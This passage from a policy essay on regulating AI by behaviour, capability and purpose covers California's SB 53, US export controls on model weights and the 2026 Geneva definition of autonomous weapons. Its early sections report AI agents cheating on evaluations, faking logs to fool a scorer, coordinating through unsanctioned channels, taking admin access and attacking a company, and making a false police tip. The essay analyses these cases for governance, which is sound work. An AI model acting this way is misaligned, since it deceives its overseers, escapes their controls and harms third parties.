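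A customer could therefore choose a model for its low published cheating rate, run fifty copies that share a work log, and see a far higher rate. The customer may also need to remove a rejected cheat from the log before other agents read it, since the results suggest that rejecting it isn't enough.

### Behaviour in Californian law

California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describes some behaviour directly. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

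1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. Deception can count before anyone is harmed, but only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

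This exception is sensible. Developers deliberately tempt their models to deceive them to see whether they will, and companies might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every deception they elicited to the state. But the Hugging Face attack shows how hard the exception is to apply. It happened during an evaluation designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the faked logs seem to fall outside the exception. However, the agents wanted to fool the developer's automated scorer, and it isn't clear that this amounts to deceiving the developer or subverting its monitoring. Someone would also have to decide whether a few small fakes demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in itself would count under the other clauses only if it had injured someone or caused harm on a catastrophic scale.

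Claude's false police tip would not qualify under any of the four, since it injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic. SB 53 requires reports only in extreme cases, so the state can't use them to learn how often agents cause less serious harm.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This allegation concerns what the company should have expected and done beforehand, whereas the question under SB 53 is whether an event fits a definition.

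Earlier behaviour is important evidence on that point. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. On June 26, almost two weeks before the ExploitGym runs began, agents gained administrator access to the internal service they later used for messages. If OpenAI's staff knew about these events in time, the company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen agents working together without permission. That would not by itself show that an attack on another company was foreseeable, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

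### Is behaviour the best evidence of risk?

The argument for classifying systems by behaviour is that harm comes from what they do rather than what they could do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest network, so a capability ranking would put it well below Astra, yet copies of Sol helped attack a real company. Incidents also reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, such as isolated agents finding one another and dividing up the work.

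Supporters add that small misdeeds predict large ones. Cawley (2026) reports this view of Gray Swan's results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks. This evidence does not show that a model with a cheating rate of 8% is ten times as likely to break into a company as one with a rate of 0.8%.

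The opposing view is that behaviour depends too much on conditions to serve as a legal category. In Vaid's experiments, the cheating rate rose from 33% to 94% when the agents saw a teammate succeed by cheating, so the same models could fall on either side of a 50% legal limit depending on what they had seen. Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the behaviour behind its worst incidents had changed considerably in later generations of models. A fixed limit would also give developers a reason to train their models to behave well on the official test, and a model that recognises the test could pass without behaving any better elsewhere.

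These objections are strong against giving each model a single behaviour score but weaker against rules for a particular deployment, where the conditions are known. A company that plans to run fifty agents with access to its accounts could test fifty agents with that access on its own past invoices. It could then report the cheating rate, the number of runs and how it detected cheating. The result would be little evidence of how the same model behaves in a hospital, but rules for the company's deployment don't require that evidence.

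According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, including how training and deployment produced those motives. That would make incidents more useful for prediction, because a regulator who knows that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat can look for other places where companies give agents such tasks.

Bad results should also count for more than good ones. One confirmed break-in proves that a system will break in under some conditions, which justifies closer supervision immediately. A clean record is weaker evidence, because a thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Regulators could therefore move a system into a stricter class on the basis of its behaviour, but they should be much slower to relax the rules for a highly capable system in response to good behaviour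 in tests.

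## Dual-use law: the 2023 US executive order and export controls

Governments regulated products that can both help and harm people long before they regulated AI. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades for an airliner can also cut parts for a missile. Lawyers call such products *dual-use*. Export law sorts them by what they can do, what their makers designed them for, and who will use them and for what purpose. It takes little account of how a product has behaved, because officials usually have to decide before the product leaves the country.

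### Three tests for an export

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, including anything that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter of such an item needs a licence only if a more specific rule applies. The US Export Administration Regulations have similar rules.

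| Test | EU regulation | US regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical list | Annex I | Commerce Control List |
| "Specially designed" | A condition in many Annex I entries, and in the definition of cyber-surveillance items | A condition in many list entries, with a detailed legal definition |
| End use or end user | Articles 4 and 5 | Part 744, including the Entity List of restricted organisations |

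Entries on a technical list mostly give measurable properties. The US entry 3A090 covers chips above a certain "total processing performance", a score that combines speed with arithmetic precision. An engineer can calculate the score without knowing who wants to buy the chip.

Other entries depend on what the developer was trying to make. Both lists include software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver *intrusion software*, meaning programs that get past a device's protections to extract data or run an outsider's instructions. The American definition of "specially designed" first covers items whose development gave them the properties responsible for the controlled function, then excludes some of them. One exclusion applies to software that its developer made for general purposes, if documents from the time support this. The test therefore relies on the developer's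 own records, much as the AI Act's test of intended purpose does.

End-use rules can apply to items on no list at all. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, known as the catch-all, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities inform it that the item may be intended for

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
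- parts of military goods that someone exported without permission.

An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The American rules also restrict named organisations and certain kinds of user, such as military-intelligence agencies in particular countries. An exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of that use. Military use can bring an export under these controls, whereas an exclusively military purpose exempts a system from the AI Act.

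Article 5, the EU's rule on cyber-surveillance, combines two of the tests. It covers an unlisted item only if the item was specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Suppose a secret police force buys a general language model to summarise intercepted messages. The purpose is repression, but nobody designed the model for surveillance, so Article 5 doesn't apply. Article 4 probably doesn't either, because the police aren't building weapons. A member state could still impose its own control on human rights grounds. If a vendor built the same model into a tool for secretly reading dissidents' phones, Article 5 would apply.

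### The "dual-use foundation model"

In October 2023, President Biden borrowed the term "dual-use" for AI in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model that met four conditions.

The order's definition covers only models trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data instead of from labels that people add. This excludes a face recogniser trained on labelled photographs. It might also exclude a model trained only on virus genomes, which could be far more dangerous. The drafters seem to have noticed this, because they set a separate and much lower compute threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences.

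The executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires at least tens of billions of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would not qualify, even if it were very good at writing attack code. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that studied open models under the order, points out that most people in AI use "foundation model" without a minimum size.

The model must be applicable across a wide range of contexts. This condition concerns the model's uses and the first concerns its training data, but a model that meets one usually meets the other.

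To meet the order's definition, a model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or it "could be easily modified" to do so. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws; and evading human control through deception. Evading human control has little to do with civil and military uses, so the order was using "dual-use" in its looser sense of useful for both protection and harm.

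The order also didn't define "easily". Fine-tuning away a model's refusals may take a few hours, whereas teaching a model to design a pathogen might take a team of specialists months. Officials would have needed a limit on cost, time or skill to apply the term consistently.

Under the last sentence of the definition, a model is dual-use even if its developer provides it with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. This makes sense because the order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, weight security and safety test results. If adding a filter had taken a model out of the definition, the government would have stopped receiving this information, even though a filter doesn't stop someone who steals the weights. The disadvantage is that a developer with excellent safeguards had the same status as one with none. That is acceptable when the consequence is a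 report, but would be much harder to defend if it were a ban on sales.

The conditions had little practical effect. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, developers had to report models that exceeded a compute threshold, so nobody had to judge how easily a model could become dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Trump's own order of June 2, 2026, Executive Order 14409, selects models more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified benchmarking process assesses a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then, but need not, let the government examine the model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The test measures the danger itself, at least in one field, but developers can't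 check their models against it because it is classified, and they can decline to take part.

### Export control number 4E091

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced what is usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS runs most US export controls on dual-use items. The rule covered chips and added model weights to the bureau's technical list, though only what Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) calls "certain closed" weights.

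The new entry, 4E091, applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the licence requirement was worldwide, but *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for companies headquartered in allied and partner countries. A developer could therefore have sent its weights to a qualifying Japanese company without applying for a licence, but would normally have needed one for a Brazilian company. Unlike most entries on the list, 4E091 used a proxy, training compute, instead of a property of the product itself.

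The entry exempted models whose weights anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, objects that this left most open-source AI outside the controls. One developer would need permission to send its model's weights to a single company in Brazil, while another could publish the weights of an equally capable model to the whole world, including the Chinese army. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the usual defence, that nobody can contain weights after publication. This is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but it doesn't explain why developers should be free to publish them in the first place, though American export law has long exempted published information, partly to protect free speech.

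Companies had until May 15, 120 days after the rule's publication on January 15, to comply with most of it. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The entry for model weights nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026.

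### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS had by then tried a different approach. On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as those abroad. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

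The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export now needs a licence. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Commerce cited an end-use rule as its reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But the letter restricted foreign nationals whether or not they had any link to military intelligence. It also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In effect,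 Commerce turned an end-use rule into a list of two named products.

Officials had apparently acted because a safeguard failed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had shown a way round Fable's protections that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The letter didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

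Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 because, he wrote, "appropriate safeguards are in place". Commerce withdrew all the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Safeguards seem to have determined the model's status in June 2026, although they made no difference to a model's status under the 2023 order's definition.

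### Is using a model an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control: a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to it. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could fix the model's safeguards.

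The case for controlling a model's outputs is stronger than it may seem, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. That would justify controls on particular answers, but to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

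The Harvard essay argues that giving someone access to a model isn't in itself an export. When the recipient is a foreigner inside the United States, the rules require a "release" of technology or source code, and a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that access is all a foreign laboratory needs to distil the model. However, skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, and BIS doesn't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the country as an export. The comparison is persuasive, although distillation can work at a scale that makes it a more serious problem than reverse engineering usually is.

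BIS's past positions also count against the June order. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not subject to its regulations. It took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but not download. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

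### The rules in late 2026

The November rule that removed 4E091 also added a control on remote access to chips, though not to models. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

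The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time. These customers could still fine-tune one, train a distilled model or run a model for many users. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them.

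The rule doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see in an online store. A Chinese company could rent a thousand chips for product recommendations without triggering the requirement, but not to train a language model, so the data centre has to find out what the company is using the chips for.

| What the foreign customer receives | US position in December 2026 |
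|---|---|
| A copy of closed weights | No list entry of their own; end-use and end-user rules apply, and BIS can require a licence by letter |
| Weights that anyone can download | Generally outside the regulations |
| Use of a model on an American server | Traditionally not an export; the June order assumed otherwise, and Commerce withdrew it |
| Use of advanced chips in a foreign data centre | The chips may need a licence, depending on the customer, the amount of computing and its purpose |

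### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose an American company has a closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that helps programmers with all kinds of work. It can also find unknown flaws in software and write exploits for them. The company has used the same weights to build a separate product that delivers and controls intrusion software. A Brazilian bank wants to test its own security, and a Chinese military-intelligence agency wants to break into foreign power grids. Each would run the weights on its own servers.

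| Test under US rules | General model, to the bank | General model, to the agency | Intrusion product, to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical list (4E091, if BIS had kept it) | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Specially designed for intrusion | Probably not controlled | Probably not controlled | Controlled |
| End use or end user | Not controlled | Controlled | Not controlled |

The technical list puts all three sales in the same class, though officials would probably license the sale to the bank and refuse the sale to the agency. Like other compute thresholds, it would also not cover a distilled version. The "specially designed" test separates the two products but does not distinguish between customers, so it would control a sale that makes a bank safer and permit one that endangers a power grid. In practice, a US licence exception for cybersecurity items would often cover the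 sale to the bank.

The end-use test gives the most sensible results, but only if the seller knows who is buying and why. The agency could buy through a front company that claims to protect banks. The EU's test is also narrower than the American one. Its "military end use" mainly means building, producing or maintaining military equipment, so breaking into a power grid may not qualify.

If the customers used the model over the internet instead, then on BIS's traditional view no export would take place, and neither the technical list nor the design test would apply. A separate American rule also restricts services, so the company would still need a licence to knowingly support the Chinese agency.

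### Does the label sort anything?

Taken literally, the EU's definition covers almost every general-purpose model. For example, a model that translates repair manuals for a hospital can also translate them for an army. Critics can fairly object that such a broad category doesn't help officials decide what to examine. The 2023 order was meant to avoid this problem by limiting its definition to models with dangerous capabilities, but as models improve, more of them meet that condition or could easily be modified to meet it. Even NTIA used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" interchangeably in its report, while noting that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities.

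The reply is that export lawyers use "dual-use" only to mark the large group of products whose sellers may have to ask who the customer is and what the product is for. The lists and end-use rules then pick out the few sales that need a licence. Laptops and lorries can serve armies too, and companies ship most of them without a licence. On this view, it is no more of a problem for most models to be dual-use than for most lorries to be.

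This is right about how the law works, but it assumes that the seller can ask buyers how they will use the product. A company that exports twenty machine tools a year can visit every buyer's factory. A chatbot provider may have millions of customers, and Anthropic couldn't establish which of its users were foreign. But a provider that hosts its model can see how customers use it every day, while a toolmaker rarely sees its product again. Hosted models may therefore suit end-use controls better than machine tools do, if the provider monitors use instead of relying on what customers say when they sign up. Such monitoring means reading a great deal of private correspondence, and Reddie warns that it turns companies into gatekeepers even though their commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

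Once a model's weights are published, nobody can check the end users, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work in this case, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the decision to publish. Requiring a licence to publish would raise constitutional problems in the United States, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The licensing decision would also have to be based on what the model can do, because before publication there are no end users to assess.

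## Autonomous weapons: the definition agreed in Geneva in 2026

Geneva is the main place where governments discuss rules for how armies may use weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Export controls affect who can buy a weapon that contains AI, but not how an army may use it, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to exclusively military systems.

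On September 4, 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a report that describes lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) mainly by what they can do. Where, when and against whom an army uses them matters mostly in the rules that follow the description.

### The expert group

The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS consists of government delegations and adopts a text only if no member state objects. For 2024 to 2026, its task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material for a possible agreement, whether legally binding or not. It met formally for ten days a year. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it during the talks.

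On the final afternoon of the last session, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline without formally missing it. The talks ended in the early hours of September 5, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The United Nations (2026) publishes transcripts of the meetings, but they come from speech-recognition software and are not official records. They are better evidence of a delegation's position than of its exact words.

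### From the December draft to paragraph 25

The definition is in paragraph 25 of the report. The group calls it a "characterization", partly to leave room for a different definition in a later agreement. The table compares the December 2025 draft with the adopted text. The draft comes from the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), and the quotations from the adopted text come from EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Aurel Sari. The table's last row follows the chair's explanation.

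| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of the same things "operating together" |
| Functions | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | It "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Only in the name "lethal autonomous weapon system" | It engages the target "in a way that results in loss of life" |
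| Human role | No intervention "by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| Targets that people define | Setting the target's parameters does not take a system out of the definition | The same, unless people determine the specific target or "specific group of targets" |

Both versions also have a subparagraph on weapons that an army uses without killing anyone.

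In September 2025, the draft definition required a system only to "select and engage a target". Whether to add "identify" was one of the most debated issues that week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Each added function makes the definition narrower. Suppose an officer marks ten aircraft as hostile and a computer decides which of them to shoot down, and when. The system could have met the 2025 definition because the computer selects and engages the targets, but it probably fails the adopted one because a person identified them.

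### Capability or purpose?

Shortly before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch read out his understanding of paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. The definition does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on either criterion.

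Much of the argument that week was about the words "can" and "to". On August 31 the chair suggested describing components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Britain wanted to keep "can", and the next day Germany, Norway and Canada were among the countries that agreed. Israel preferred "to" because it thought this linked the components more clearly to the functions that make a weapon autonomous. Norway answered that without "can", the subparagraph on non-lethal uses would have no real effect. The United Nations (2026) transcript of the August 31 debate shows that Ireland also opposed a third option, "designed to", which it considered a loophole.

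The difference matters most for weapons that have an autonomous mode but don't always use it. The weapons in this table are hypothetical. The answers under "to" are less certain than the others because the word could mean either what the parts are doing or what they are for.

| Weapon | "Can" or "is capable of" | "To" | "Designed to" | Primary function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone built to find and attack vehicles without help | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
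| Air defence gun with an automatic mode that its crew rarely uses | Covered | Perhaps only in automatic mode | Covered | Doubtful |
| Surveillance drone that attacks by itself if it loses its radio link | Covered | Perhaps only after it loses the link | Covered | Not covered |
| Remote-controlled drone that soldiers reprogram to choose its targets | Covered once reprogrammed | Covered once reprogrammed | Doubtful | Doubtful |

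The best argument for a capability test is that a drone can be reprogrammed after it is sold. Under a "designed to" test, a manufacturer could sell a remote-controlled drone, document it as such, and leave the buyer to install the targeting software. Whether the drone met the definition would depend heavily on the manufacturer's own records, as it does with "specially designed" in export law.

Capability is also a difficult criterion because software can change it overnight. A remote-controlled drone with a good camera and processor may need only an update to start choosing targets. If "capable" covers anything a weapon could do after an update, the definition includes a large share of modern armed drones. If it covers only what the installed software can do, a state can avoid the definition by waiting until a war begins to install the update. The 2023 US executive order on AI had a similar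 problem with models that "could be easily modified". Paragraph 25 uses the present tense, which favours the narrower reading, but the chair's explanation didn't address updates.

Outsiders would also struggle to check a weapon's capability. AISI could measure what GPT-6 Astra does on a simulated network because it had access to the model. An inspector looking at a drone can't see whether its software waits for an operator's approval, and armies keep that software secret. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. An honest government can therefore use a capability test to decide which of its weapons to treat as autonomous, but the test does little to help other governments check that decision.

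The chair's explanation isn't part of paragraph 25 either. No delegation disputed it when he invited comments, which gives it some weight. But a government that later prefers a test based on purpose could argue that it agreed only to the written text.

### Which parts belong to the weapon

Germany and Denmark supported changing "functionally integrated" to "operating together" as a simplification, and the chair told delegates that the meaning was essentially the same. Sari disagrees. He argues that under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station can send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon system.

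"Operating together" could describe a much looser arrangement. Suppose an army connects twenty surveillance drones, a computer that recognises tanks, and three missile batteries. On Monday one drone finds a tank, the computer confirms it, and the nearest battery fires. On Tuesday a different drone and battery do this. The combination that identifies, selects and engages the target changes each day, and nobody can list its parts in advance.

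This matters because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be legal to use. EJIL: Talk! suggests that a state might have to review a sensor that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, merely because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. Sari doesn't think a broad definition is necessarily a flaw, but it isn't clear that the delegations intended this one.

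His reading is a little too broad if it makes each sensor an autonomous weapon, because the text requires the combination to be capable of all three functions. A surveillance drone that can't fire or give an order to fire doesn't become a LAWS by itself. It is more reasonable to review the network as one system and repeat the review when the army adds a component that changes what the network can do. That would still be demanding for an army that connects new sensors every week.

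Even on the broad reading, the draft definition would not cover software that only recommends targets to people. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes this exclusion, and that some people think such software raises similar concerns.

### When a person has chosen the target

Paragraph 25(a) deals with weapons such as "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target a person has picked. Under its first sentence, a system stays within the definition if people set only the characteristics of potential targets, for example "any tank in this valley". Under the second, a system falls outside the definition if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group.

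Norway worked through some examples on September 1, while the wording was still under discussion.

| What the operator has chosen | Norway's reading |
|---|---|
| One enemy vehicle, identified by its licence plate | Outside the definition |
| One convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road | Outside the definition |
| Enemy combatants A, B and C, in different parts of the battlefield | Within the definition |
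| Anything that is an enemy combatant or an enemy vehicle | Within the definition |

In Norway's view, the tanks in the convoy form one group because they are together in space and time, so the operator doesn't have to pick out each tank. The three combatants are individually known but have no such connection, so a weapon sent to attack all three would count as autonomous.

In den Bosch, the chair, gave a different reason for the exclusion three days later. He explained that a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion doesn't apply if the system decides which members of a general category to attack. His explanation gives the same result as Norway's reading for the convoy and the general category, but it may give a different result for the three combatants. Because a person has chosen A, B and C by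 name and the weapon has no discretion over whom to attack, they could well be a specific group under his explanation, however far apart they are.

Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted a stricter rule and supported the phrase "group of specific targets", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had suggested. Under that wording, a missile that received the convoy as a whole and chose which tank to hit would have stayed within the definition, because a person would have had to determine every tank. The adopted phrase, "specific group of targets", allows a weapon to make that choice without falling within the definition.

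The exclusion also fits awkwardly with a definition based on capability, because it depends on what people do in a particular attack. A missile that can recognise tanks is a LAWS when a soldier fires it into a valley to hit whichever tank it finds, but may fall outside the definition when the soldier sends it after one convoy. A lawyer who reviews the missile before the army buys it can't know which attacks it will carry out, so the review has to assume the most autonomous use. In combat, a commander has to decide for each attack whether the missile meets the definition.

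### How long a choice of target remains valid

Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland worried about how long a weapon could operate after a person had chosen its target. Ireland pointed out that the operator's assessment gets worse the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. For example, suppose an officer selects a convoy at noon and launches a drone that can search for six hours. If the convoy can move at speed *v* in any direction, the area in which it could be after time *t* is

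A = π(vt)².

A convoy travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres after one hour and 181,000 after six. Roads would limit the area, but the drone would still have many more chances to find the wrong vehicles. Two ambulances might also have joined the convoy since the officer last saw it.

Brazil therefore proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people had also determined when and in what circumstances the attack would happen. The chair suggested a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Japan thought this might be too precise to determine technically, and that it was unclear what "engagement" covered. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore objected that nobody can determine circumstances such as a sudden change in the weather or an enemy's reaction. It proposed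 requiring people to take the *anticipated* circumstances into account.

Israel opposed such a condition, arguing that once a person has chosen the target, a human has made the critical judgment. This argument is convincing for a missile that hits a ship two minutes after launch, but much less so for the six-hour drone, because the convoy had no ambulances when the officer judged it.

China objected that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War. The operator can't know exactly when such a weapon will go off, so a condition about the moment of engagement would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. China preferred to delete the condition or to make it a factor that people *may* consider.

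China's objection is weaker than it sounds, because an extra condition on the exclusion matters only if a person has already determined the specific target. Nobody does that with an ordinary landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, so the exclusion could not have covered it anyway. Whether a pressure switch "identifies" and "selects" anything is a separate question. The objection does apply to an explosive charge that soldiers place to destroy a particular vehicle when it next passes, since they know the target but not when it will come. Singapore's wording would have handled that case, because the soldiers could consider who else uses the road and how long to leave the charge there.

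The explanation In den Bosch read out on the last day covers what counts as a specific group, but not how long before an attack people can choose that group.

### What "lethal" excludes

The word "lethal" was in the expert group's name and mandate, but the laws of war (international humanitarian law) don't use it to decide which weapons to regulate. These laws also protect civilians from injury and their property from damage. Panama and Denmark made this point, but South Korea, Greece and Israel wanted the definition to mention lethal force.

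Belgium feared that this would exclude weapons that have no inherent ability to kill, such as cyber weapons and less-lethal weapons. It already considered the word "lethal" in the name a major concession. Switzerland offered "with force" as a compromise, and Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark could accept it.

The final text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", rather than "with force" or "with lethal force". Under subparagraph (b), a system remains within the definition even when an army uses it for something else. According to the chair, "is capable of" also applies to the way a system engages its target. A drone that can kill people is therefore a LAWS even on a mission to destroy an empty bridge.

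Belgium's worry was still partly justified, because subparagraph (b) covers non-lethal uses of a system only if the system can also kill. A program that breaks into an army's network by itself and erases its supply records would probably fall outside the definition, as would a robotic boat that can only tangle another vessel's propellers. A program that attacks a power grid is harder to classify, because it might kill people in hospitals without targeting them.

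The gap is small for conventional weapons, since almost anything that fires bullets or carries explosives can kill. Denmark also pointed out that the laws of war apply whatever the definition covers. But the definition fits autonomous hacking worst, and autonomous hacking has improved very quickly in 2026.

### Rules on how armies use the weapons

Paragraph 25 doesn't make any weapon illegal. Switzerland described the text as having two tiers, one prohibiting certain systems and the other regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version restricts systems that can't comply with the laws of war and affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for compliance.

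Deployment context matters much more in these rules than in the definition. Two identical guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles are equally capable, and both meet the definition. But if a warship switches one on for twenty minutes in the middle of an ocean, and an army leaves the other running for a month beside a civilian airport, only the second is likely to encounter an airliner.

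To deal with this difference, the group's 2023 report had already said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical area and scale of its operation. On September 3, In den Bosch told delegates that a paragraph in the new draft's part on human control was essentially in line with the 2023 language (United Nations 2026 transcript). When he presented the adopted report later in September, he said it also required that people be able to understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations transcript).

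Governments disagree about how much control this requires. In Türkiye's view, the report doesn't demand constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, or rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under these positions, a commander who approves a patrol area in the morning might have exercised enough control over an attack in the evening. Supporters of stricter rules would object for the same reason Ireland gave about targets, since the commander's knowledge of the area is by then many hours old.

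Human Rights Watch calls the final text significantly watered down, and blames Russia and the United States among others. It lists several deletions:

- references to the design and development of weapons;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- a reference to ethical considerations;
- international law other than the laws of war.

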